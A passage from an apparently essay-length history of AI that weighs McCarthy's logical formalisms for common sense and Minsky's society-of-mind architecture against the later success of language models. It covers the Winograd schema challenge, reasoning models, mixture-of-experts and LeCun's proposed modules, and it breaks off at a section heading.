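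Researchers did find ways around this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, last revised substantially in 2016, describes the frame problem in its technical form as "more-or-less solved." McCarthy had hoped a simple theory of abnormality would be enough for all his applications, but he later admitted that it hadn't worked when he tried it.

McCarthy argued against using probabilities to handle defaults because people often don't have the numbers, and some defaults aren't about frequency. For example, a builder who makes a birdcage without a top can't demand payment on the ground that the customer never said the bird could fly. The customer is relying on a convention about what people have to mention, which would hold even if most birds couldn't fly. This is a good argument against treating every default as a statistic, but it doesn't show that a machine has to represent the convention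 in logic.

### Missionaries, cannibals and a bridge

For many years, McCarthy's test problem was an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. How can everyone get across?

The computer scientist Saul Amarel had found a very compact representation for it. Three digits give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. There are only 32 combinations, and a student can easily write a program that finds a solution in eleven crossings:

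331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

McCarthy was interested in how to get from the English text to the three digits. McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, imagined giving the puzzle to a dunce, who proposes to walk half a mile upstream and cross by a bridge. Nothing in the puzzle rules one out. If told there is no bridge, the dunce suggests a helicopter, then a winged horse. When he hears the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. No list of exclusions would be long enough. Circumscription excludes all these possibilities at once by assuming that nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle and common knowledge require. McCarthy added that on a real riverbank this assumption would be a conjecture, and someone should check for a bridge.

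He also wanted a program to cope when the story changes. In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) defined *elaboration tolerance* as the ability to accept changes to a representation of the facts without starting over. He listed twenty variations on the puzzle. In one, each bank has an oar, and rowing two people takes two oars. In others, the boat leaks and someone has to bail, or three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him. A person can understand any of these from one extra sentence, but Amarel's three digits cannot represent an oar or a conversion.

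McCarthy's logical versions did somewhat better. In one variation, a missionary is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water, so four missionaries and four cannibals can cross. To allow for this, McCarthy could edit the formula that limits the boat's load to exclude Jesus from the count, but he had to know exactly how the formula was written. He called this kind of edit "education by brain surgery." He could also add a sentence that let Jesus cross with any group. This gave the right answer but didn't mention water, and he thought it seemed like a cheat.

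Forty-five years after the advice taker, McCarthy wrote that he did not know how to write a formalization that would tolerate even most of his variations on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. He had made a mistake in one variation, writing that four missionaries and four cannibals can cross in a boat that holds three, but five of each can't. Joohyung Lee showed him that five of each can also cross.

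### What he required in 2004

In his slides of March 2004, McCarthy listed what a human-level program must be able to do. Besides being able to learn facts by being told them and to tolerate elaborations, it needed these abilities:

- *Reality behind appearance.* It must relate what it observes to what is there, such as a flat image to the solid object that produced it.
- *Independence.* It must revise its own concepts when it meets new problems or information, without depending on a person to do it.
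- *Self-awareness.* It must regard itself as an object and an agent, and be able to observe its own mental state.
- *Counterfactuals.* It must understand claims about what would have happened otherwise, such as that a driver who overtook near the top of a hill would have crashed head-on if a car had come over it.

The last of these is hard to handle in ordinary logic, where "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. No car came over the hill, so it would also be true that if one had come, everyone would have been fine. McCarthy wanted an interpretation of such statements from which the driver could conclude that he should change his habits.

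The list also included knowledge of other agents' goals and fears, reasoning about vague things such as the purposes of the United States, and a connection between automatic and deliberate action, as in getting keys out of a pocket.

McCarthy said that these requirements held whether a system was based on logic or imitated biology, as a neural network does. He thought biological approaches should work eventually, though they would have to become more general. If logic succeeded, he wrote, researchers would understand how to represent the information that people use to achieve goals, but a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance "without the understanding." He had already conceded in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that people don't seem to use logic as their basic internal representation, so perhaps something else would work better for machines too. But he said researchers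 had been looking for an alternative since the 1950s and had found nothing ready for the common sense informatic situation.

### The Winograd schema challenge

A few years later, researchers who shared much of McCarthy's outlook devised a test of common sense that a computer could grade. Hector Levesque, a logician at the University of Toronto, proposed it around 2010 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gives as its first example "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." A program has to say which of the two objects "it" refers to. The answer is obviously the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small."

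A *Winograd schema* is such a pair of sentences, which differ in a word or two and require opposite answers. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so simple tricks don't work. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will be right for one sentence of each pair and wrong for the other, and its expected score is 50 percent. People score about 95 percent.

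The designers also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. They rejected a pair in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were either pregnant or carcinogenic, since only the women could be pregnant and only the pills could be carcinogenic. They considered the remaining schemas "Google-proof" and wrote that access to a large body of English text would probably not help much. To do better than guessing, a program would have to work out what was going on.

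Good schemas were hard to write. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, recall that Davis wrote about three an hour, working an hour a day for a month in the summer of 2010. The collection never reached 300 sentences. At the only contest, in 2016, the organizers first tested six programs on 60 easier pronoun problems, mostly from books and articles. Most contestants had hand-coded only the knowledge that the published examples required, and their programs did no better than chance on new ones. The best program, which used a neural network, got 58 percent. No one won a prize, and there was no second round.

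Within about three years, programs were scoring close to human level. The figures below come from Kocijan and colleagues, except the 2018 figure, which comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023).

| Date | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | 285 original sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | 273 of the original sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | True-or-false version with unpublished sentences | 89.0% |
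| November 2019 | 273 of the original sentences | 90.1% |

The 2019 programs were language models with further training on pronoun problems. Most of the improvement came from the large body of text, which the designers had expected to be of little use.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's three original authors, think the programs had not acquired common sense. They wrote that the challenge was easy for people and easy to grade, as they had intended, but was not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. Another group found that a program could solve 37 of the 273 sentences through word associations, such as the one between "roof" and "repaired." Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed much of the apparent progress to lax scoring, flaws in the sentences and leakage from the training data, and found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these. Leakage of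 the exact answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 89 percent score was on unpublished sentences.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in a February 2011 email to Davis that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was right, but that seems too generous. The decisive technique wasn't specific to pronouns, since developers used the same kind of pretrained model for translation, summaries and answering questions. In 2022 it was reasonable to doubt that this amounted to common sense. But Kocijan and colleagues also suggested harder tests, such as reading a long document and answering free-form questions about it, or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions, and language models now do both every day.

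They drew another lesson from the episode that bears directly on McCarthy. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve pronouns because people use it to do so. But machines can solve a problem differently from people, and a method that seems essential to the people who use it may not be.

### Abilities without the formalisms

By 2026 machines have gained many of the abilities on McCarthy's list. In *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, McCarthy (2005) complained that no existing program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the Web. Language models learn much of their science from such text and can apply it to problems the textbooks don't contain. Given the missionaries puzzle in English, a current model will usually accept an added sentence saying that there is a bridge, or an oar on each bank, and will assume that the boat doesn't leak unless someone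 says so. It can also explain what a driver should learn from the collision that would have happened if another car had come over the hill. Coding agents also reason about counterfactuals when they work out what a program would have done if one line had been different.

These abilities have been uneven. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave a close relative of the missionaries puzzle to models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. With three pairs of people, the puzzle takes eleven crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made an illegal move after about four, although it could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks and pegs. The researchers suspected that larger river-crossing puzzles were rare in the training data. Alex Lawsen pointed out that they had also marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles with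 six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution (the limit is five pairs, as Lee had told McCarthy).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an old model, so its failure is weak evidence about current ones. But McCarthy hoped to expose exactly this kind of skill, which depends on how familiar a puzzle is, by demanding a program that could handle a whole set of variations.

Independence and self-awareness are the weakest items. A language model can pick up a new concept during a conversation or keep notes about it, but changing its weights lastingly normally takes further training, which people arrange. Its reports about its own thinking can be wrong. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it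 described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Machines acquired these abilities without McCarthy's formalisms, so they didn't need them. Nobody gave language models frame axioms or a list of abnormalities to minimize. A language model doesn't keep a database of sentences that it must check after every action, so the frame problem in its technical form doesn't arise.

The wider problem of relevance does arise for language models. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking." Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, argued that rules for deciding what is relevant would need further rules for recognizing the context, and so on without end. Nobody has to write such rules for a language model. It learns from examples what usually matters, as training adjusts how strongly each earlier word affects the next prediction. It can still overlook something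 important, as people do.

A defender of McCarthy can reply that a trained network may contain equivalents of his mechanisms that nobody designed, and there is some evidence for this. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They found that its internal activity encoded what was on each square. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. This is a modest case of finding the reality behind an appearance. Lindsey and colleagues found something like a default rule in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A mechanism for declining to answer questions about people is active by default, and recognizing a familiar name suppresses it, much as being a penguin cancels the presumption that a bird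 can fly.

The reply supports McCarthy's description of the problem more than his research plan. If training can produce a default with exceptions, researchers didn't have to work out the logic of defaults first. The reply also risks being true by definition, because an observer can describe almost any sensible behavior as nonmonotonic reasoning. The Othello experiment avoids this problem because the researchers changed a particular internal representation and the predictions changed with it.

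McCarthy would still have had a reason to prefer his own approach. Anyone who reads the five rules about birds can see why the program concludes that a penguin can't fly, and can correct the program if it is wrong, whereas finding one default inside a language model took a team of specialists.

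## Was Minsky right that a mind needs many different kinds of machinery?

McCarthy spent decades looking for a good way to represent common sense. Minsky came to believe that no single way, logical or otherwise, would be enough, and that AI researchers were missing an understanding of how to make many different methods work together. He told *Discover* that people are resourceful "because they have several ways to do everything," and quickly switch to another when one fails. In his 2010 interview with NOVA, he suggested that a thinking machine would need 20 or 30 methods, plus an administrator to work out what kind of problem it faced and choose which method to use.

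He traced this belief to a robot project that he and Papert started in the 1960s to build machines with eyes and hands. One researcher tried to find the edges of objects, but some edges were hidden or faint, and others were only decorations on a surface. Another tried to identify surfaces by their texture and shading, which also worked only some of the time. Minsky recalled that they finally installed several methods at once. This made the robot more robust, but neither it nor any of its descendants up to the mid-1990s was ever really reliable. So the example shows that combining different methods helped, but not that it was enough.

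### Frames

The robot project also led to Minsky's first proposal. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974), he complained that most theories built thinking from pieces that were too small, such as separate logical sentences. He proposed a larger unit, the *frame*, which holds what someone knows about a familiar type of situation, like a child's birthday party. A frame has slots for the details, and most slots start with a default value. A birthday frame might have a slot for food, with cake as the default. If the food turns out to be ice cream, the program changes that slot and keeps everything else. If too little of the situation fits the frame, the program follows links to another one, perhaps the frame for an ordinary lunch.

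Minsky used a cube to show how frames could save work. Suppose a robot sees two faces, A on the left and B on the right, and then moves to the right. Face A disappears, B is now on the left, and a new face, C, comes into view. A program that started again from nothing would lose what it knew about A and have to analyze B again. Minsky's program would switch to a second cube frame, copy B into the slot for the left face, store A in a slot for a hidden face, and analyze only C. If the robot moved back, the program could restore the first frame without analyzing anything. Minsky hoped that organizing knowledge in large, ready-made structures would explain why people see and think so quickly, whereas Moravec would look to the hardware for speed.

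Minsky apologizes in the essay for proposing structures without always specifying the processes that would use them. In *The Frame Idea*, a later page on the essay's reception, he wrote that its vagueness had helped, because with more detail other scientists might have tested the theory instead of contributing their own ideas. That may well be how the essay became influential, but it's a poor defense of a theory, since a test could have shown whether frames worked.

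### Agents and K-lines

Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) divides the mind into *agents*, which its prologue describes as "many little parts, each mindless by itself" (quoted in Durusau, *The Society of the Mind*, 2013). In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Push Singh, a student of Minsky's, compared an agent to a simple subroutine or data structure. For example, a child builds a tower using agents that each contain no concept of a tower. An agent named Builder turns on another named Add, which turns on Find, Get and Put to locate a block, pick it up and place it.

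A society like this needs some way to remember which agents to use. In *K-Lines* (Minsky, 1979), Minsky first proposed the *K-line*, a kind of wire that attaches to whatever agents are active when someone solves a problem. Turning on the K-line later turns on the same agents. The book's section on K-lines illustrates this with an image from Kenneth Haase, a student at MIT. If you smear your hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle, every tool you use will have red marks on it, and the next time you can take out all the red tools before you start. If you use other colors for other jobs, some tools will end up with several colors.

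A new problem is rarely identical to an old one, so the K-line's agents have to join those already at work on the new problem. *Re-membering*, the next section of the book, describes how the two groups might cooperate if all goes well. But a K-line can also record agents that were tried and didn't help, just as the paint also marks a wrench that didn't fit. Minsky acknowledged that K-lines would need "more clever policies" to prevent this, which is again the credit-assignment problem he had identified in 1961.

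The book's general conclusion, in *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, is that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle."

### Joan's unfinished report

*The Emotion Machine* (2006) adds the administrator. In a draft of one chapter, *Thinking* (Minsky, 2005), Minsky proposed that a mind contains *critics*, each of which recognizes a particular type of difficulty, and *selectors*, which respond by turning on a different "way to think." He gave these rules as examples:

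| What a critic recognizes | What the selector turns on |
|---|---|
| The problem seems familiar | Reasoning by analogy |
| The problem seems unfamiliar | A different description of it |
| It still seems too difficult | Dividing it into parts |
| It seems too complex | Replacing it with a simpler problem |
| No other method works | Asking another person for help |

His everyday example is a woman named Joan, who is making no progress on a project report. A critic recognizes this and suggests a break. Wandering around her house, she passes an untidy stack of books and straightens it. Minsky guessed that the critics active at that moment were the ones that keep her home tidy, so she saw the books as clutter rather than something to read. Then she has an idea for the report and goes to her desk to type a note, but the T on her keyboard is stuck. She knows how to fix it, but she also knows she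 might forget the idea while she does, so she writes the note by hand.

If she still has trouble with the report when she returns to it, then under the rules in the table she could recall how she organized a similar report, divide this one into sections, write a simplified version first, or call a colleague. Higher-level critics monitor this process. After repeated failures, for instance, one of them might switch her to a different set of critics.

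This is a plausible description of how people get unstuck, but most of the theory's content would have to come from a full catalog of critics and ways to think. Minsky gave long lists of both and admitted that he had no systematic way to classify either. Without the catalog, the model can explain almost anything Joan does after she has done it but predicts very little.

### From St. Thomas to two simulated robots

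In April 2002 twenty people met on St. Thomas, in the U.S. Virgin Islands, to discuss how to build such a machine. *The St Thomas Common Sense Symposium* (Minsky, Singh and Sloman, 2004) describes the meeting. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher at the University of Birmingham, had designed a similar layered architecture. The participants agreed that no single technique could handle a wide enough range of problems. Most also agreed to begin with a simulated world in which a few characters play with blocks and have to reason about objects, each other and their own mistakes.

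After the meeting, Sloman worked out a series of increasingly difficult tests. In the first, a person climbs a ladder to take a box from a shelf. In a later one, someone asks him why he is climbing. "To get the box" is a good answer, and "to increase my height above the floor" is correct but not sensible. Near the end of the series, the rungs are loose, and the person has to refuse to climb and explain why.

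The participants disagreed about many other things. Ashwin Ram and Larry Birnbaum pointed out that the architecture's components were still unclear. Douglas Lenat, who ran the CYC project, estimated that an adult's common sense might take 100 million units of knowledge, more than a hundred times what Minsky and Papert had guessed in 1970. Minsky criticized "baby machines," which start with very little structure and are supposed to learn the rest. He thought the concept was sound but nobody knew how to make it work yet.

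McCarthy's views had moved closer to Minsky's by then. In 2002 the two men published a paper with Sloman, Singh and six others. According to Storry's (2007) summary, it started from the view that commonsense reasoning is too hard for any single AI technique.

For his doctorate, Singh built a working part of the design. *EM-ONE* (Singh, 2005) describes a program that controls two simulated one-armed robots, Green and Pink. Green tries to finish a table by attaching a leg, but can't do it with one arm, so it calls Pink. Pink sees Green holding a stick, wrongly infers that Green is taking the table apart, and starts to remove a leg. Green complains, works out that Pink hadn't seen the first attempt, and tries again while Pink watches. Pink then holds up the table so that Green can insert the leg.

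The program did a lot of social reasoning for 2005, and its critics did recover from a mistaken inference. But Singh had written the critics by hand, along with the small collection of stories that the program used to reason by analogy. He implemented only three of Minsky's six layers and left out most of the variety that was the point of the design. The program made its inferences in what he called a "rather uniform" way. He put off both the mixture of reasoning methods and the parallel representations to a successor, EM-TWO, and died in 2006.

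Singh also remarked that his program could have run on the technology of the early 1970s. This slightly supports the adequacy claim, but the program could build only one table in one simulated world. Minsky doesn't seem to have thought that EM-ONE settled much. He told *Discover* that nobody had ever built a system with knowledge about thinking that it could use to get better at solving problems.

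### Why Minsky expected uniform methods to fail

Minsky's main argument was that problems differ in their causal structure. When many causes each contribute a little, as when the pixels in a patch of an image show whether it is skin or cloud, adding up the evidence works well, and neural networks are good at that. When there are a few causes but a slight change in any of them can alter the result, as in checking a computer program, logic works better. Analogy suits many problems in between, including most social ones. He thought a method ideal for one of these types would be bad at another.

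In notes for a talk, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?* (Minsky, 2008), Minsky wrote that formal logic was too rigid to exploit analogies, rule-based systems didn't scale up well, and neural networks didn't support reflective thought. He told *Discover* that a neural network "can't do logical reasoning" because it can't understand what any probabilities it calculates mean.

This was never true of all neural networks. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simple threshold units can carry out logical operations, and Minsky had read their paper as a student. He had made a more careful case in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (Minsky, 1990), where he wrote that purely numerical networks were "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well." Part of the trouble was that a uniform network has to solve a subproblem with the same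 units it is using for the main problem, so work on the subproblem overwrites the earlier work. Minsky added that enough short-term memory might easily fix this.

In that essay, Minsky also conceded, as he seldom did elsewhere, that neural networks had developed slowly partly because they needed computation and memory "too prodigious" for the 1960s. So by his own account, hardware had held back one of the kinds of machinery he thought a mind required.

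### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published the best-known statement of the opposite view in March 2019. In a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that keep improving as computing power grows win in the long run, and named two, search and learning. In his account, researchers usually try to build in what they know about a subject. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method using far more computation overtakes their approach.

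One of his examples is speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Another is computer vision, where researchers once searched for edges and standard shapes, much as Minsky's group had, until neural networks that learned their own features did far better. In 2008 Minsky complained that no program could tell a dog from a cat. Six years later, Pierre Sermanet won a contest on that task with a neural network that was about 99 percent accurate.

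Sutton and Minsky largely agreed that a mind contains great variety, but they disagreed about where it comes from. Sutton called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex." Minsky took this complexity as a reason for researchers to build many mechanisms, while Sutton concluded that they should build only the methods that can find and capture it, and leave the rest to learning.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people still build a good deal into these systems. Image-recognition networks, for example, worked well partly because their designers had built in the fact that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. This is a fair objection to the claim that learning does everything, but it supports Minsky less, because developers have since built in less structure. They now use one design, the *transformer*, for text, images, sound and computer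 code. It is a stack of nearly identical layers, each mixing information from different positions in the input. In 2022 Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single transformer, Gato, on 604 tasks. With the same learned numbers, it could caption pictures, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, though often not as well as a specialist. Minsky had written in his 1990 essay that making a trained network do something else would generally require changing all its connections.

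### Networks that reason

Reasoning models are the most direct test of Minsky's claim about logic. They are language models further trained, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write out long chains of intermediate steps. This text serves as the short-term memory that Minsky thought uniform networks lacked.

Parity, the problem that defeated simple perceptrons, shows why writing down intermediate steps helps. To find whether an odd number of inputs are on, a network with a limited number of layers would have to combine all of them in a few steps. If it can write down a running result, it only has to combine two numbers at a time. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the running results are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means that an odd number of inputs are on. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved more generally that transformers can solve a much larger class of problems when they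 can write intermediate steps.

Results in mathematics followed the pattern Sutton described, and showed that a neural network can do logical reasoning without a separate logic machine. In 2024 Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a hybrid that Minsky would have recognized. Neural networks proposed steps, a formal proof language checked them, and a separate engine for geometry made logical deductions. People had to translate the problems into formal language first. A year later, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six, working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. By 2026 such models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

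Training can also produce something like critics. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that it had rewarded only for correct final answers and the right format. During training, the model's score on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. It also began to write longer solutions, go back over its work and try a different approach when one failed, as Minsky's reflective critics were supposed to do, although nobody had programmed such critics into it. DeepSeek had tried adding a separate model to judge each step, and reported that the benefits didn't justify the extra computation.

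This would have surprised Minsky, who as late as 2008 was repeating Newell's doubt about learning from wins and losses alone. The doubt still has some merit, because R1-Zero started from a language model already trained on trillions of words of text. Rewards for right answers could strengthen habits of checking that were already in that text, but they would probably have taught an untrained network nothing.

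### Variety that nobody designed

The parts of a trained network share a uniform design but do different things. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that one neuron in a small language model responded to French text. Disabling it made the model worse at predicting French and had much less effect on other languages. Researchers disagree about how many neurons have one clear job, but experiments like this show that some do. Similarly, the two pathways that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku work on the same addition problem in different ways at the same time.

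Developers deliberately divide *mixture-of-experts* models into parts, which looks like Minsky's plan, but they do it for efficiency, so the models are weak evidence for him. In DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, most layers contain 256 small networks, or experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each word or piece of a word. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, which saves a great deal of computation. The word "expert" is misleading, because all 256 have the same design and differ only in what they have learned. When Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral AI examined a similar model in 2024, they found no obvious specialists in biology or philosophy. The router's choices seemed to depend more on syntax, such as the indentation in computer code.

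The text that reasoning models write provides better evidence. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), whose title echoes Minsky's, Junsol Kim and colleagues compared reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary language models. The reasoning models' text was much more like a conversation among people with different personalities and expertise, who ask questions, disagree and settle their differences. When the researchers strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise, one model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle roughly doubled. When they trained a small model with rewards for accuracy but not for conversation, it still became more conversational. These experiments suggest that the disagreement helps produce the right answers. But all the voices come from one network and differ in viewpoint more than in mechanism, whereas Minsky wanted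 neural networks, logic and stored cases to compensate for one another's weaknesses.

Tool use comes closer to that. A current model can run a program, search the web or send a proof to a checker. These are different kinds of machinery designed by people, and the model acts as the administrator that selects among them. The gains can be modest where the model is already strong. On a 2025 mathematics exam, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 92.7 percent alone and 99.5 percent when it could run programs. Tools matter more when a task requires current facts, exact calculation over a lot of data, or a guarantee that a proof has no gaps. Minsky was right that a machine does better with access to several methods, although he expected that researchers would have to write the administrator.

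Teams of agents are harder to interpret. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead model directing several others did 90 percent better than a single model on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks. In a related analysis, it found that the amount of text the agents processed explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from doing more work in parallel. The agents were also similar, since they were two versions of the same company's model with different instructions.

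Minsky's view has held up well as a description of minds but badly as advice to researchers. Capable networks develop specialized parts, use more than one method at once and change methods when they get stuck. But Minsky thought that people would have to identify the ways to think, build them separately and design the system that manages them, and he dismissed the search for one general method as a mistake. A fairly uniform network, trained by one general learning procedure with a great deal of data and computation, produced much of the variety he wanted. The missing-ideas claim therefore loses some support, because the catalog of critics was one of the ideas supposed to be missing.

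Variety matters however it arises, as a supporter of Minsky could say, but this defense makes his thesis much easier to satisfy. Almost any large system that does many things will have parts that do different things, so finding such parts in a network can't show that he was right about how to build a mind.

### LeCun's six modules

Some researchers still want to design the main parts of a mind in advance. In June 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a longtime skeptic of language models as a route to human-level AI, published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He proposed a machine with six modules:

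- *Perception* estimates the current state of the world.
- The *world model* predicts what will happen next, including the results of possible actions.
- The *cost* module measures how undesirable a state is, and includes a part that learns to predict future costs.
- *Short-term memory* stores past, present and predicted states along with their costs.
- The *actor* proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
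- The *configurator* adjusts all the others for the task at hand.

To plan, the actor proposes actions, the world model predicts their results, and the cost module evaluates those results. The actor then improves the proposed actions, and the cycle repeats. For familiar tasks, the actor can react directly without planning. This split between planning and reacting resembles the one between Minsky's deliberative and reactive layers. The configurator does roughly the job of his selectors.

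But LeCun's design has far fewer kinds of machinery than Minsky's. All six modules are, or could be, neural networks, and nearly all of them learn by backpropagation. LeCun also suggested that people have a single world model that they reconfigure for each situation, whereas Minsky would have said they have many. LeCun's proposal is therefore a compromise between Minsky's view and Sutton's, in which designers choose the main parts and learning fills them in.

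In 2025 Meta tested part of the idea with V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how robot arms should move to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, in laboratories that weren't in its training data. V-JEPA 2 had no configurator, and LeCun's paper had left open how one would learn to divide a task into steps. For the longer tasks, Meta's researchers did this themselves by giving the robot pictures of each intermediate goal.

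## Why did the pioneers think AI had stalled?

By the 1990s, neither McCarthy's logic nor Minsky's society of agents had led to a program with the common sense of a small child. Moravec blamed a lack of computing power, while McCarthy and Minsky mostly blamed researchers and the institutions that funded them. If the bottleneck claim is right and ideas set the pace of AI research, something must have slowed researchers in finding new ones.

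### "Brain-dead since the 1970s"

Minsky was harshest in a speech at Boston University, where he said that "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s" (Baard, *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research*, Wired News, May 2003). He complained that the builders of expert systems, programs like MYCIN that apply specialists' rules, had to start over for each new subject because the rules never gave the programs common sense. He thought only Lenat was trying to build a comprehensive store of common sense, and Lenat's CYC by then held more than a million hand-entered rules. He also said graduate students were wasting three years of their lives "soldering and repairing robots, instead of making them smart."

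Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, replied that the last fifteen years had been very exciting. Brooks, who ran the MIT laboratory that Minsky had co-founded, suspected that Minsky had been talking about him, and said that robotics work was driving some of the advances in computer vision. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University gave the reply that has aged best. He said that researchers were building systems that "detect very subtle patterns in huge amounts of data," which could also describe a language model.

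Minsky returned to robots in May 2011, at an MIT symposium on what had become of AI. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes him asking why nobody had a robot to send in to fix Japan's damaged nuclear reactors. *Of minds and machines* (Hardesty and Trafton, 2011) reports that machines from iRobot, the company Brooks had founded, were already measuring radiation there. Minsky still had a point, because he was asking about robots that could make repairs.

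### Fashion, secrecy and money

Minsky thought that researchers copied one another. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, Horgan (2026) describes a day in May 1993 with Minsky, who accused the field of "physics envy," the wish to reduce the brain to simple formulas. Minsky also blamed what he called the investment principle, people's tendency to keep doing what they have already learned to do well.

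In early 2007 he told *Discover* that AI "ran out of high-level thinkers." He estimated that 20,000 or 30,000 people were working on neural networks and 40,000 or 50,000 on statistical prediction, but he knew of only three or four who studied reasoning by analogy, which he considered essential. He listed neural networks among the methods that weren't making much progress because they were too simple, though five years later they produced the biggest advance in decades.

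Minsky also accused AI researchers of hiding their failures. In notes for a 2008 talk, he wrote that physicists win Nobel Prizes for recognizing a theory's deficiencies, while AI researchers conceal limitations to keep their investors. He gave *Discover* the example of a researcher who announces that a program recognizes handwritten characters 79 percent of the time but doesn't mention what went wrong with the rest. Handwriting recognition was a poor example, because in 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues had described a neural network that read more than 99 percent of handwritten digits correctly, and they printed images of all 82 digits, out of 10,000, that it misread.

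Minsky's remaining complaint was about jobs and funding. He told NOVA that nearly all his early students became professors but almost none did after the 1970s, partly because professors were living longer and seldom retired. He said the National Science Foundation had once funded people rather than proposals, but agencies now wanted to know what a researcher would do in each month of a contract. He remembered Bell Labs refusing to work on anything that would take less than forty years. But LeCun's group began its work on digits at Bell Labs in the late 1980s, when, by Minsky's account, such laboratories were already disappearing.

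Minsky usually dated the trouble from about 1980. According to Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, improvements in chips from about 1975 until the early 1990s went into replacing shared mainframes with a computer on every desk. The price of computing fell a thousandfold, but the power available to an individual scientist hardly changed, which fits Minsky's date. Fashion and secrecy are harder to date, and Minsky offered no evidence that either got worse around 1980.

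### McCarthy's fellowships and the 2006 anniversary

Two meetings in July 2006 marked fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, one at Dartmouth and, a day later, a symposium for fellows of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. According to notes by Chao and Aggarwal, McCarthy said at the symposium that too much AI research was on applications. He thought human-level AI was more likely to come from individuals doing basic research than from programs recommended by committees. He added that he had never worked on a topic suggested by a committee.

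His remedy was for some agency to award fellowships to young researchers as individuals. He expected one in twenty to break through. If each fellow's chance is independent of the others', the chance of at least one breakthrough among twenty fellows is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

With sixty fellows, the chance of a breakthrough rises to about 95 percent. McCarthy didn't say how long a fellowship would last or how big a breakthrough he meant, but the estimate seems hard to reconcile with his timing claim. If he could estimate a researcher's chance of a breakthrough, he could also have given rough odds of human-level AI arriving in a given decade. He came close to doing so at Dartmouth, where he called human-level AI likely but not assured by 2056.

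McCarthy had an older complaint about method. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* he urged researchers to separate the problem of what a program must know about the world from the problem of how it should search for answers, and to concentrate on the first. He thought much of the work being done at the time was misdirected, but he asked ARPA not to take sides. Language models succeeded without this separation, since one training process teaches them both facts and how to use those facts.

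The Dartmouth meeting showed how far the field had moved. Eugene Charniak said there that statistical methods had taken over language processing because they worked. At the symposium, Minsky, disappointed with AI since 1980, recalled Charniak's early analysis of a children's story about a kite. Simon Osindero, who worked with Geoffrey Hinton, gave one of the more than three dozen other presentations at Dartmouth, on more powerful neural networks. That summer, Osindero, Hinton and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train networks with many layers, one layer at a time, which helped revive neural networks.

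### Too little knowledge, or the wrong kind

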